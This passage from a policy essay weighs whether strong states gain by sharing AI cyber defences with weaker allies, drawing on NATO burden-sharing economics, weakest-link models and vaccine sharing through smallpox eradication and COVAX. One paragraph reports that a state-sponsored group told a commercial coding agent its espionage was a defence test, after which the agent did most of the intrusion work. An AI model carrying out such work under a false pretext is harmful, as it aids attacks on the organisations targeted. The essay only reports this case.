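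The strongest ally can also leak secrets. One American defence official admitted to the Washington Post that the United States could not hold Japan to a standard that America itself could not meet.

### Staging posts

An attacker may route an attack through an ally's computers to hide its origin, or because the target trusts the ally's connections. In the NotPetya attack, for example, the GRU used a server in France to reach computers in Ukraine. France has far more money and specialists than Ukraine, but the attackers needed only one server there.

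A more recent campaign also relied on a service in a strong state. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators presented the work to the model as a test of defences, then left it to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. The group did not need a poorly defended ally as a base, because it could use a commercial product.

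An attacker looking for a staging post can choose from every computer on the internet, including those in states outside the alliance. The weakest link is therefore the weakest in the world, and improving one ally's defences hardly changes it. The exception is an ally whose connections get special trust, such as a direct link between two defence ministries. This is a case of connected networks, where helping the ally does make its partners safer.

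Attackers can also target strong states directly. The US Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* alleges that the officers who attacked Ukrainian systems before the 2022 invasion also targeted 26 NATO countries.

### The obligation to respond

An attack that damages only one ally can still burden the others if they have promised to defend it. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, count as an armed attack under their alliance.

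NATO came closest to this in Albania. On 15 July 2022 hackers linked to Iran shut down Albanian government websites and the portal for public services, in a country that provides 95 per cent of its government services online. According to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the attackers entered through a Microsoft SharePoint flaw that had been public since 2019 and used ransomware, then a program that wipes disks. CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a summary by the US cybersecurity agency, adds that they had been in the network for about 14 months and had been copying emails.

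Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran in September, the first time a state had done so over a cyberattack. On 9 September the hackers attacked again, hitting the police system that records who enters and leaves the country, and queues formed at the borders. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Its allies condemned Iran and sent help, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. The prime minister called the damage minimal compared with the attackers' presumed aims.

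This channel resembles the weakest-link rule because a severe enough attack on any member raises the question of a joint response. But governments decide what counts as severe enough, and the Albanian case required little of the allies. An attack on a poorly defended member would require far more if it killed people or came during a military crisis. A donor that funds an ally's defence does so partly to avoid having to decide whether such an attack calls for a joint response.

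The CCDCOE summary also suggests why Iran chose Albania. The country shelters about 3,000 people associated with the MEK, an Iranian opposition group, and the July attack came a week before a planned conference of the group's supporters. The United States had encouraged the exiles to accept Albania's offer of asylum. Albania's risk therefore came partly from a policy its stronger ally supported, which gives that ally a reason to help even if none of the damage crosses the border.

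### When the damage stays at home

A donor has a selfish reason to protect less secure allies when they share networks or secrets with it, but many breaches involve neither. On 17 April 2022 the criminal group Conti began attacking Costa Rica's public bodies with ransomware, and a second group, Hive, hit the social security fund on 31 May. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* lists 27 institutions as targets, all of them Costa Rican. The government refused to pay the $20 million Conti demanded and had to shut down its tax and customs systems. Teachers went without pay, health workers could not open medical records, and on 8 May the president declared a national emergency.

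*The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance*, a World Bank paper (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and colleagues, 2024), estimates that Costa Rica lost about $30 million a day for 56 days, or roughly $1.6 billion in total, which is 2.3 per cent of its GDP. The customs shutdown must also have cost some foreign traders money, but the infection did not spread to other governments as NotPetya had spread between companies. The paper repeats the claim that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, but in Costa Rica, its leading example, the damage fell almost entirely on the country itself.

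Breaches in poorer states may more often stop at the state attacked than spread to its allies. Vergara Cobos (2024), in *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, finds that about 30 per cent of publicly disclosed incidents in developing countries hit public administration. Some 59 per cent of incidents in these countries are politically motivated, compared with 20 per cent in high-income countries. An attacker who wants to embarrass or paralyse a government does not need to reach its allies. The figures come from press reports and specialist websites, which miss many incidents, especially in private firms, so they probably overstate the share that hits governments.

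The remaining reason to help such a state is that the state itself would benefit greatly. Vergara Cobos estimates that a developing country that cut its major disclosed incidents from about 50 to 7 over the study period could raise its GDP per capita by 1.5 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a cross-country correlation, which may only reflect that richer, better-run countries suffer fewer incidents. Even so, a donor that wants to reduce harm to its allies should prioritise the states that would lose most from an attack, which are often not those most closely connected to its own networks.

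## Why a stronger state might pay for a weaker one's defence

Economists have studied since the 1960s why states spend their own money on protecting weaker allies, usually with NATO as the example. They first explained why large members of an alliance carry more than their share of the cost. Later they examined when a rich state also benefits from funding a poorer one's own defences, which is closer to what sharing a frontier model would involve.

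### Why large allies pay more

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its gross national product on defence, and Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained such differences by national interest alone, while some Americans attributed them to their own country's sense of responsibility.

In their theory, deterrence is a public good that follows the summation rule. In their example, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 4. When the two are allies, Big Atlantis buys all 10 and Little Atlantis free rides, like the two less willing states in the earlier three-state example.

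In practice the small ally usually buys some defence of its own, because free defence from an ally works like extra income, and a state spends part of any extra income on defence and the rest on other things. The small ally still contributes a smaller share of its income than the large one does. The alliance also buys too little defence overall, because each state weighs the full cost of an extra unit of defence against only its own part of the benefit.

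Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by GNP and by the share of GNP spent on defence, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. The correlation was statistically significant, but there were plenty of exceptions. The largest was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy and the second-heaviest burden, at 7.7 per cent. Without Portugal the correlation would have been 0.73.

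If small allies contribute little because it suits their interests, scolding them will not change much. Olson and Zeckhauser thought American appeals for "fair" shares would be divisive and ineffective. The appeals have continued, and President Trump was still complaining about burden-sharing around the time of the July 2026 summit, according to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026).

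### When defence also brings private benefits

Portugal's army added something to NATO's strength, but Portugal paid for it mainly because it was fighting to keep its colony in Angola. Later economists built such cases into a joint-product model, in which military spending produces some benefits for every ally and others only for the state that pays.

*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) contrasts nuclear and conventional forces. A credible threat of nuclear retaliation protects fifteen allies as well as it protects three. Troops on a border protect the country behind them first, and they are spread more thinly if they have to cover a longer frontier. Until the mid-1960s NATO relied on the nuclear threat. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a doctrine of meeting an attack with a matching level of force, and members then needed usable armies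 of their own. An ally with neglected conventional forces became a weak link that might draw an attack.

The link between size and burden faded at about the same time. Earlier tests, reviewed in Sandler and Shimizu's *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found a significant correlation up to 1966 or 1967 and almost none afterwards. The paper's own tests also found almost none from 1999 to 2009, then the first sign of its return in 2010. With so few countries, such tests can miss a moderate effect, so the results do not prove that free riding stopped. George and Sandler's *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (2024) used a different method on the years 1991 to 2022 and did find free riding, which was greatest for equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel.

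Cyber defence has both shared and private benefits. Finding flaws in shared software helps every ally, much as a nuclear guarantee does, while a state that secures its own tax system mostly helps itself. The joint-product model implies that small allies will pay for at least some work on their own systems without being asked, but will leave the work on shared software to the producer states.

### What NATO members pay in 2026

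At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP a year on defence by 2035. Of this, 3.5 per cent is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and 1.5 per cent is for wider security, which includes cyber resilience, according to Pkhaladze's *NATO After the 2025 Summit*.

The pattern of core spending now looks very different from 1964. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an Estonian think tank's analysis of the figures NATO released in July, lists the members expected to pass 3.5 per cent this year.

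| Member | Core defence spending in 2026, per cent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 5.11 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| Europe and Canada together | 2.53 |
| Slovenia (lowest) | 1.61 |

The United States is somewhere above 3 per cent. Four of the five leaders border Russia, and Greece has a long-standing dispute with Turkey, so the ranking follows danger much more closely than size, as the joint-product model would predict. (Sandler and Murdoch thought in 2000 that the Baltic states had little to offer NATO and were unlikely to join, but they joined four years later.) In dollars the United States still spends more than all the others combined, an expected $850 billion against $634 billion at 2021 prices. That is 57 per cent of the total, compared with about 71 per cent for the 14 countries of 1964.

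Other allies spend much less. NATO's secretary general reported in March that every member had reached the older target of 2 per cent in 2025, according to Al-Monitor (2026). But the revised figures that ICDS used put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below that target. Albania, where Iranian hackers shut down government services in 2022, spent 1.48 per cent.

Spending on wider security is harder to follow. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expects 17 members to meet the 1.5 per cent guideline this year, nine years early. The category also covers pipelines, and roads and bridges that can carry heavy military vehicles, so a member could reach 1.5 per cent while doing very little for its networks. Pkhaladze worries that governments will spend most of the new money on armoured vehicles, jets and air defence and underfund newer fields. The pledge therefore gives a donor little assurance that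 a poorly defended ally will fix its own systems.

### When a gift pays the giver

In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, a rich state helps its allies by buying more defence for itself. Under the weakest-link rule, extra spending at home adds nothing while a poorer ally is less protected, so the rich state may do better by paying for the ally's defence. Vicary and Sandler modelled this in 2002, and *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) reports an experiment based on their model.

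Two states have the same preferences and different amounts of wealth. Each divides its wealth between its own consumption c and its contribution to protection, g. How well off a state is, its utility, is

U = A c^(1−a) G^a, with G = min(gR, gP)

Here gR and gP are the rich and poor states' contributions, G is the protection both enjoy, and A only sets the scale. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state cares about protection. If a state could choose G freely at a price of 1 per unit, it would spend a fraction a of its wealth on protection.

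The lab version uses A = 10 and a = 2/3. Suppose the two states have a total wealth of 10, of which the poor state has 1.75 and the rich state has 8.25. The poor state spends two-thirds of its wealth, or 1.17, on protection. The rich state would like 5.5 units, but anything it spends beyond 1.17 is wasted, so it spends 1.17 and consumes the rest. Its utility is about 21.3.

If the rich state can send money, the poor state puts a = 2/3 of each unit it receives into protection, and the rich state spends another 2/3 at home to match. The rich state therefore gives up 1 2/3 units of consumption for 2/3 of a unit of protection, a price of 2.5 per unit. It is willing to pay this high price because it has a lot of consumption and very little protection. The best transfer is 2.25, which raises G from 1.17 to 2.67, the rich state's utility from 21.3 to 28.7, and the poor state's from about 9.3 to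 21.2.

The donor needs no generosity to do this. It stops giving when the poor state's share of the combined wealth reaches

a/(1 + a)

which is 40 per cent when a = 2/3. A poor state that starts above this share gets nothing, and one that starts below it gets enough money to reach it. Put another way, a gift of money pays when the donor is more than 1/a times as rich as the recipient, here 1.5 times.

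Under the summation rule, the donor would have no reason to make the same gift at a price of 2.5 per unit, because it could buy protection for itself at 1 per unit.

### Money or help in kind

An income transfer is money that the recipient can spend as it likes, while an in-kind transfer is the protection itself. In theory, the choice makes no difference for the values above. If the donor gives 2.25 units of protection directly, the recipient cuts its own contribution and consumes what it saves, so the outcome for everyone is the same as with money.

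Lei and colleagues tested this on 140 students in New Zealand, pairing a rich player with a poor one for 30 rounds. In each round the pair had 10 units of wealth between them, divided either 8.25 to 1.75 (strong inequality) or 6.25 to 3.75 (mild inequality). Each player could first give some of their wealth to the other, then decided how much of the rest to put into protection. Some pairs could send only money, some could only contribute directly to the partner's protection, and some could choose.

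Players could transfer and contribute only whole units, which moves the theoretical optimum slightly. The rich player should send 3 units under strong inequality and 1 under mild inequality. In both cases, protection should be 3, and the rich player should earn 27 and the poor one 25. The table gives averages for rounds 11 to 30, after the players had learned the game. The rows without aid come from the payoff tables because every pair had the option of aid.

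| | Protection | Rich player's payoff | Poor player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong inequality, no aid (theory) | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| Strong inequality, money | 2.46 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Strong inequality, in kind | 2.77 | 25.7 | 23.1 |
| Mild inequality, no aid (theory) | 2 | 25 | 19 |
| Mild inequality, money | 2.42 | 23.5 | 22.0 |
| Mild inequality, in kind | 2.20 | 22.1 | 20.3 |

Aid in kind worked better than money when the recipient was very poor, but worse otherwise. Under strong inequality, recipients of money kept part of it for their own consumption, which aid in kind made harder. Under mild inequality, the recipient could fund much of its own protection, so with aid in kind both players contributed to the same project and often misjudged what the other would do. Pairs wasted about 0.3 units more per round on mismatched contributions with aid in kind than with money.

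When inequality was mild, rich players earned less than they would have in theory by giving nothing, which is a warning for donors. But players without aid might also have fallen short of the theory, as they did in other weakest-link games, so it is hard to say whether the aid was wasted. When inequality was strong, the gain from aid was too large to doubt.

Rich players who had the choice usually gave aid in kind instead of money. Under strong inequality they gave in kind 264 times and sent money 34 times. Under mild inequality they gave in kind 212 times and sent money 67 times, even though money worked better. Lei and colleagues suggest that they wanted control over how the recipient used the aid. Governments probably want the same, and a company that sells access to a model has a further reason to give access instead of cash. This preference does no harm to an ally with very little money.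 Japan was closer to the mild case, because its trouble in 2020 was not a lack of money.

### When help replaces the recipient's own effort

Moral hazard arises when a party takes less care because it is protected from the consequences. An ally that expects help may spend less on its own security, and an American official might reasonably ask why the United States should reward it for that.

In the model's example, moral hazard offsets a third of an in-kind gift of 2.25. The recipient contributes 1.17 without help but only 0.42 after the gift, a fall of almost two-thirds. The gift therefore raises protection by 1.5, and the recipient consumes the other 0.75. The donor still gains, because its utility of 28.7 already accounts for the recipient's cut.

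If the recipient is poorer still, with a share below about 14 per cent, the donor's best policy is to pay for all of the recipient's protection, and the recipient spends everything it has on consumption. With a share of 10 per cent, for example, the donor gives 3 units and spends 3 at home. The recipient's lack of effort might be tolerable for a dyke, which a foreign contractor can build. It would be a serious problem in cyber defence, where somebody in the recipient's ministry has to know which machines exist and install the fixes. If local staff leave because foreigners are doing the work, the donor may not be able to replace them at any price.

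Moral hazard should be worse between most allied networks than in this example, because effort above the minimum also contributes to security there. This brings back free riding, as in Arce and Sandler's games.

Fear makes an ally less likely to cut its own defence effort when others help. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that in an all-out war or extreme danger, a state may put everything it gains from its allies back into defence. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States contributed more and more. The Baltic states today spend the most in NATO relative to their income, although the alliance has promised to defend them. Moral hazard is therefore a smaller risk with allies that feel threatened than with those that do not believe they are a target.

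### Conditions on aid

The students attached no conditions to their gifts. A government can do better by insisting that the recipient keep up its own effort, as the table shows for the same two states.

| Case | Donor gives | Recipient's own contribution | Protection | Donor's utility | Recipient's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 21.3 | 9.3 |
| Aid in kind, no conditions | 2.25 | 0.42 | 2.67 | 28.7 | 21.2 |
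| Aid in kind, recipient must keep contributing 1.17 | 1.97 | 1.17 | 3.14 | 31.4 | 17.9 |

When aid is conditional, the donor gives less and gets more protection. The recipient does worse than with unconditional aid, but nearly twice as well as with no aid, so it should accept.

Once it receives help, the recipient is tempted to reduce its own effort. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that a large ally's threat to withhold help is usually weak. The large state values the common defence more highly, so it loses more by withdrawing, and it gains less from bargaining hard because the small state contributes little anyway. The enemy would also become stronger if the small ally fell to it. In the example, a donor that tolerates the reduced effort gets 28.7, while one that cuts off all help gets 21.3. The recipient would lose even more, dropping from 21.2 to 9.3, so it has some reason to take the threat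 seriously, but it can still reduce its effort if it guesses that the donor will not follow through.

Sharing costs by fixed percentages avoids such threats. NATO's members paid for common pipelines and supply depots this way, each covering a negotiated percentage of every project. On Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had 63 per cent of the 14 countries' national income and 74 per cent of their military spending, but paid only 37 per cent of these common costs. Poorer members contributed larger shares of their income than richer ones. They had other reasons to contribute, since the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries. Still, a small ally that pays 2 per cent of a joint fund gets 50 dollars' worth of work for each dollar it puts in, so it has little to gain by holding back. Allies could pay the same way for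 a team that uses a frontier model to test software they all use.

### Software that costs little to copy

The model assumes that wealth is scarce and that a unit of protection costs the donor as much to give away as to keep. Both assumptions need checking before anyone uses the model to decide who should get access to a frontier AI system.

The value of a in the experiment is far too high for real governments, since none would spend two-thirds of its wealth on protection. NATO's 1.5 per cent for wider security is a more plausible figure. With a = 0.015, the threshold falls to about 1.5 per cent, and a gift of money benefits the donor only if the donor is more than 67 times as rich as the recipient. By GNP, the United States in 1964 was 74 times as rich as Denmark but only 13 times as rich as Italy. Gifts of money work poorly here because the recipient would spend only 1.5 cents of each extra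 dollar on protection.

Help in kind can benefit the donor at a much smaller wealth gap. Lei and colleagues note that the two kinds of aid have the same threshold only when a is above about 0.26. Below that, the donor can give the recipient more protection than the recipient would ever have bought, and the recipient cannot convert the surplus into anything else. With a = 0.015, in-kind help benefits the donor when it is more than about 4.3 times as rich as the recipient. On these assumptions, the United States had a selfish reason in 1964 to give in-kind help to every ally in the table, though the recipient again contributes nothing of its own.

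The case for sharing is stronger still when a defence can be copied. Sending a patch to one more country costs almost nothing, and sending a report of a flaw costs little more. If a gift is free, a donor bound by the weakest-link rule gains from helping any ally less protected than itself, however rich that ally is. Olson and Zeckhauser would class such a defence as a collective good, because the donor can extend it to others at little or no extra cost.

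Sharing AI defences still takes some resources. Testing an ally's own systems requires computing power and, above all, the time of specialists who could be working for the donor. Managed access needs staff to vet users and watch for misuse. The recipient must check each reported flaw and install each fix, and getting the report for free does not reduce that work. The transfer model still applies to this labour, which is scarce in every ally and scarcest in the poorest. A recipient that gets a model but no money for salaries may find that staffing has become its weakest link. Money, which looked inefficient in the calculation above, may then be the more useful gift, provided that the donor can see that it pays for the staff.

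## What vaccine distribution shows about sharing protection

The best-documented attempts by rich states to protect poorer ones are in public health. In the campaign against smallpox, donors got their money back many times over. During the COVID-19 pandemic, donors and recipients needed the same scarce doses at the same time, and most recipients had to wait.

### Smallpox and the weakest-link rule

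Smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people in 1966 and killed 1.5 to 2 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. It spread only from person to person, so it would disappear for good once it stopped spreading in every country.

Suppose that an infected person passes the virus to R others when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, that number falls to R(1 − p), and outbreaks die out when it is below 1. The share that must be immune is therefore

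p* = 1 − 1/R

With R = 5 this is 80 per cent, which is also the vaccination coverage that a report by the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed in 1959. If n countries have immune shares p1 to pn, and each is large enough to keep the virus going by itself, eradication requires

min(p1, p2, ..., pn) > p*

This is the weakest-link rule with a threshold. Vaccinating more people in a country already above p* does not help eradication, but a country below it can reinfect the others. Refugees returning after Bangladesh's war of independence brought smallpox back to the country, which had been free of it, and a few years later refugees from Ethiopia took it into Somalia.

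Average coverage could mislead within a country too. Some Indian districts reported 90 per cent coverage in the early 1960s, but vaccinators had filled their quotas partly by vaccinating the same schoolchildren many times. Outbreaks continued in slums and remote villages and among travelling workers. In the 1970s the campaign relied less on mass vaccination, and teams instead searched villages and markets for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone nearby. Having enough people to reach each outbreak quickly therefore mattered more than high coverage everywhere. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

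### Who paid for eradication

The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. International donors paid $98 million of the total, and the countries where the disease was endemic paid $200 million.

Rich countries had already protected themselves as Brooks's islander does, by building a dyke on the neighbour's side. They vaccinated their own people for as long as smallpox existed elsewhere. In 1968 the United States spent $92.8 million on this, and complications from the vaccine killed nine people. International donors together gave only slightly more than that to the eradication campaign over 13 years. Eradication let the United States stop vaccinating, and every 26 days it now saves as much as it gave to the campaign in total.

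Donors were slow to act on these incentives. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) puts the ratio of global benefits to costs above 400 to 1 and notes that funding was still hard to raise. In the first half of the 1960s the WHO spent about $0.5 million a year on a job it had estimated would cost about $98 million. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarises Barrett's argument, attributes this to free riding among the rich countries. Although eradication followed the weakest-link rule, its funding followed the summation rule, because a dollar bought the same amount of vaccine whichever donor gave it.

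On these figures, the United States could have paid the donors' whole share and still saved more than it spent within a few years. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958 and promised 25 million doses, but the United States committed serious support only in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson was looking for a project to mark International Cooperation Year.

### COVAX and the 2021 target

COVAX, launched in April 2020 before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, was the main attempt to share the vaccines. It was run by the WHO, UNICEF, CEPI (a vaccine development fund) and Gavi (an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries). Countries would buy together from many manufacturers to spread the risk that a particular vaccine might fail. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 lower-income economies.

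By the end of 2020, 190 economies had joined COVAX. But Gavi (2023) says in its closing statement that COVAX began with no cash reserves and so could not sign many early contracts with manufacturers. Richer governments had the money and signed their own. COVAX had raised $2 billion for vaccines by November 2020 and eventually raised more than $12 billion, but much of that came too late to secure early doses.

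The first COVAX doses reached people in a lower-income country in January 2021, 39 days after vaccination began in a high-income one. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of the year. At the end of March, the Indian government restricted vaccine exports as infections surged there, which cut COVAX off from its main supplier, the Serum Institute of India. That spring, Devex reported that COVAX had delivered 54 million doses to 121 countries.

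Medical Xpress' *COVAX cuts global COVID vaccine supply estimates by a quarter* (2021) reports that COVAX had delivered 245 million doses by early September, instead of the 785 million it had planned. COVAX cut its forecast for the year from 1.9 billion doses to 1.425 billion, according to Axios' *COVAX cuts 2021 forecast for available COVID doses by a quarter* (2021), and the WHO asked rich countries to put off booster shots until at least the end of the year. The *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022*, published by UNICEF, lists other causes besides the export bans. Manufacturers and governments had prioritised bilateral deals, some producers had trouble expanding, and some had applied late for regulatory approval.

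India's decision is hard to condemn on the numbers. About 80 per cent of the Serum Institute's doses had been meant for COVAX. Health Policy Watch reports an estimate that the institute's vaccines prevented 3.6 million deaths in India in 2021 alone. Gavi estimates that COVAX's doses prevented about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income economies over the whole programme. Both figures come from models, and COVAX would have saved more lives with an earlier supply. But a government with overflowing hospitals was unlikely to send most of its vaccine abroad, whatever agreements it had signed. Gavi (2022) concluded that planners should expect hoarding and export restrictions in the next pandemic.

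### From delivery to injection

Large deliveries arrived only in the third quarter of 2021. Donor governments then gave away surplus doses that were close to expiry, often at short notice. In January 2022 a UNICEF official told the European Parliament that poorer countries had turned down more than 100 million doses offered through COVAX in December alone, mainly because the doses would soon expire. Health ministries need weeks of notice to hire vaccinators and book refrigerated transport, and without it doses expire in warehouses.

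According to Gavi's evaluation of COVAX, supply no longer limited vaccination in 2022, and demand had begun to fall. COVAX provided nearly $2 billion to help turn vaccines into vaccinations.

By the time it closed at the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies and supplied 74 per cent of the COVID-19 doses that low-income countries received. Two-dose coverage in the 92 lower-income economies was 57 per cent, against 67 per cent worldwide. Among health workers in these economies, whom most countries prioritised, it was 84 per cent. COVAX therefore came fairly close to its goal of equal coverage, but about two years late, after the period in which vaccines would have saved the most lives.

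### Whether sharing pays the donor

COVAX's slogan, "no one is safe until everyone is safe", is a weakest-link argument. The biological reason for it is that a virus mutates more where more people are infected, and a new variant can then spread back to countries that have vaccinated nearly everyone. Three groups of epidemiologists have modelled how much a rich country could therefore gain by sharing vaccines.

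Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, simulated the pandemic in 152 countries through 2021 under five vaccine distributions, each using the actual total number of doses. One was the actual distribution. In the scenario with the most sharing, all countries pooled their vaccines from the start of the year and divided them in proportion to their unvaccinated populations. In the other three, each country began to share after vaccinating its over-65s, its over-40s or everyone eligible.

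Full sharing would have prevented 296 million infections and 1.3 million deaths, cutting global deaths by 13 per cent. Deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent in low-income countries but risen by 22 per cent in high-income ones, where infections would have been 43 per cent higher. Sharing by age, with the world's oldest people first, would have reduced this conflict a little, with deaths rising by 16 per cent in high-income countries and falling by 30 per cent in low-income ones. Sharing only after rich countries had vaccinated their over-40s would have achieved much less, because most low-income countries had had large outbreaks by then.

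The gain for everyone comes from a second version, in which countries that give doses away also relax their restrictions more slowly. Global deaths then fall from 133 to 84 per 100,000. Much of the fall occurs because total infections stay too low for the Delta variant to arise. This explanation is the weakest part of the argument, because the model makes the virus's average infectiousness depend only on how many people worldwide have been infected so far. Scientists later traced Delta to samples taken in India in late 2020, before any sharing could have begun. The result also assumes that people in rich countries would have accepted longer restrictions so that their governments could send vaccine abroad.

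*Vaccine nationalism and the dynamics and control of SARS-CoV-2* (Wagner, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler model of two regions, one of which controls the vaccine and chooses what fraction to share. When infected people do not travel between the regions, keeping every dose looks very good for the region that has them. Hoarding protects that region much less in a second version of the model, where travellers carry infections across and faster-spreading strains that arise in one region reach the other. When transmission is 20 per cent higher in the poorer region, equal sharing still gives the richer region slightly more cases than hoarding does, but total cases are slightly lower and fewer dangerous strains emerge.

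Equal sharing was best for the two regions together when they were alike and vaccines were plentiful. If the poorer region had less transmission, there were fewer cases overall when the richer region kept more than half the doses. If supplies were small and immunity faded quickly, sharing more than a small fraction did little good. Wagner and colleagues did not fit the model to particular countries, so it can show which conditions matter but not how many doses a government should have sent.

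*Economic factors promoting vaccine nationalism in the face of viral evolution* (Freedman, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much vaccine a producing country would share if it wanted only to minimise its own infections over time, counting future infections for less than present ones. If each year of delay reduces an infection's weight by 1 per cent, the producer does best by sharing about 30 per cent of its vaccine. If the reduction is 20 per cent a year, it does best by sharing none. Sharing gives the producer more infections in the first two years but fewer infections from variants later, so a government that faces an election or a panic has a strong reason to hoard. The best share for the producer rises with contact between the producing and receiving countries, as the weakest-link argument implies.

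How sharing helps depends on how infectious the virus is. If each patient with the original strain infects two others on average, sharing 40 per cent of the vaccine lowers the chance of an escape variant only from 40 to 37 per cent, and most of the benefit comes from milder waves after a variant appears. If each patient infects 1.5 others, sharing can stop the outbreak in both countries, and the chance of an escape variant falls from 18 to 2 per cent.

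The economic case for the donor is larger on paper. *COVID-19 pandemic, vaccine nationalism and counterfeit products* repeats an estimate that vaccine nationalism could cost the world economy about $9.2 trillion, from a study commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce and published in January 2021. The study assigned up to 49 per cent of the cost to rich countries, even if they had vaccinated all their own people, because their firms buy from and sell to countries where workers would still be falling ill. NotPetya's losses spread to customers in much the same way. The $9.2 trillion figure was a forecast, at the top of the study's range, for a year in which poorer countries got almost no vaccine. But even a hundredth of the rich countries' part of it would have been several times what COVAX raised.

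### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments have tried to settle the terms of sharing before the next pandemic. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement after three years of negotiation. The committee vote was 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States had announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO and the negotiations.

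The central bargain is that countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that use this material give something in return. According to the official release quoted in Connected to India's *WHO member states adopt historic Pandemic Agreement to strengthen global health security*, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, "targeting 20%" of their production. The WHO would distribute these according to risk and need.

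The rules for this exchange belong in an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and the agreement opens for signature only once the assembly has adopted the annex. As of December 2026, six years after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, no state is yet obliged to share vaccines. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the assembly gave them another year. At a meeting in September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, whether to exclude influenza, and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Negotiators now aim to have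 the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Poorer allies could strike a similar bargain, offering samples of malicious software and records of intrusions in return for AI defences. Attackers often try new methods on less well-defended states first, as Russian hackers did in Ukraine, so this information would give the donor early warning and a reason beyond generosity to keep the exchange going.

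### Lessons for AI defences

The need for a delivery system carries over most directly. In the model that Freedman and colleagues use, the recipient must pay for its own vaccine distribution, and the share of the vaccine that reaches people is

min(f_A, f_B)

where f_A is the share the producer sends and f_B the share the recipient can distribute. If a donor sends a ministry 100 reports of software flaws and its staff can fix ten, the donor has protected it from ten. A producer that expects waste will send less, and in the model it sends less than it would like to if distributing a dose costs the recipient more than about 1.25 infections.

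In Freedman and colleagues' model, the producer can also help pay for distribution, but it chooses not to. Paying would benefit the producer only if the recipient agreed at the same time to accept more vaccine, and neither side moves first. In the transfer model of Lei and colleagues, by contrast, the donor gives first and the recipient then responds, so giving can benefit the donor. Allies could avoid the problem of neither side moving first with an agreement that ties the donor's money for staff to the recipient's promise to install fixes, or with an international body that organises both.

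Vaccine priority lists also offer a model for cyber defence. Health workers in lower-income countries were vaccinated well ahead of everyone else because countries had decided early who should come first. An ally could rank its hospitals, power stations, water utilities and payment systems before a crisis, so that the first fixes do not go to whichever ministry lobbies hardest.

Producer states can also block exports of AI, as the US directive of June 2026 showed. India restricted vaccine exports when its own people were dying, and a producer state under heavy cyberattack might likewise keep its best models and specialists for itself. COVAX was badly exposed to India's restrictions because it depended so much on one Indian company, the Serum Institute. An ally that relies on a single American model is in the same position, and the model's developer can't overrule the US government, just as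 the Serum Institute couldn't overrule India's.

The largest difference between vaccines and AI defences is scarcity. Britain cannot use a dose it gives to Kenya, which is why full sharing raised deaths in the rich countries in Moore and colleagues' simulation. A patch, however, protects the donor just as well after every ally has installed it. Sharing patches therefore involves little of the trade-off between the donor's early losses and later gains that drives Freedman and colleagues' results, though sharing specialists' time does involve it.

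Donors could also stop spending on smallpox once they had eradicated it, but programmers write new software flaws every year. The United States would still have to defend its own networks after helping every ally, so it cannot expect anything like the 26-day payback.

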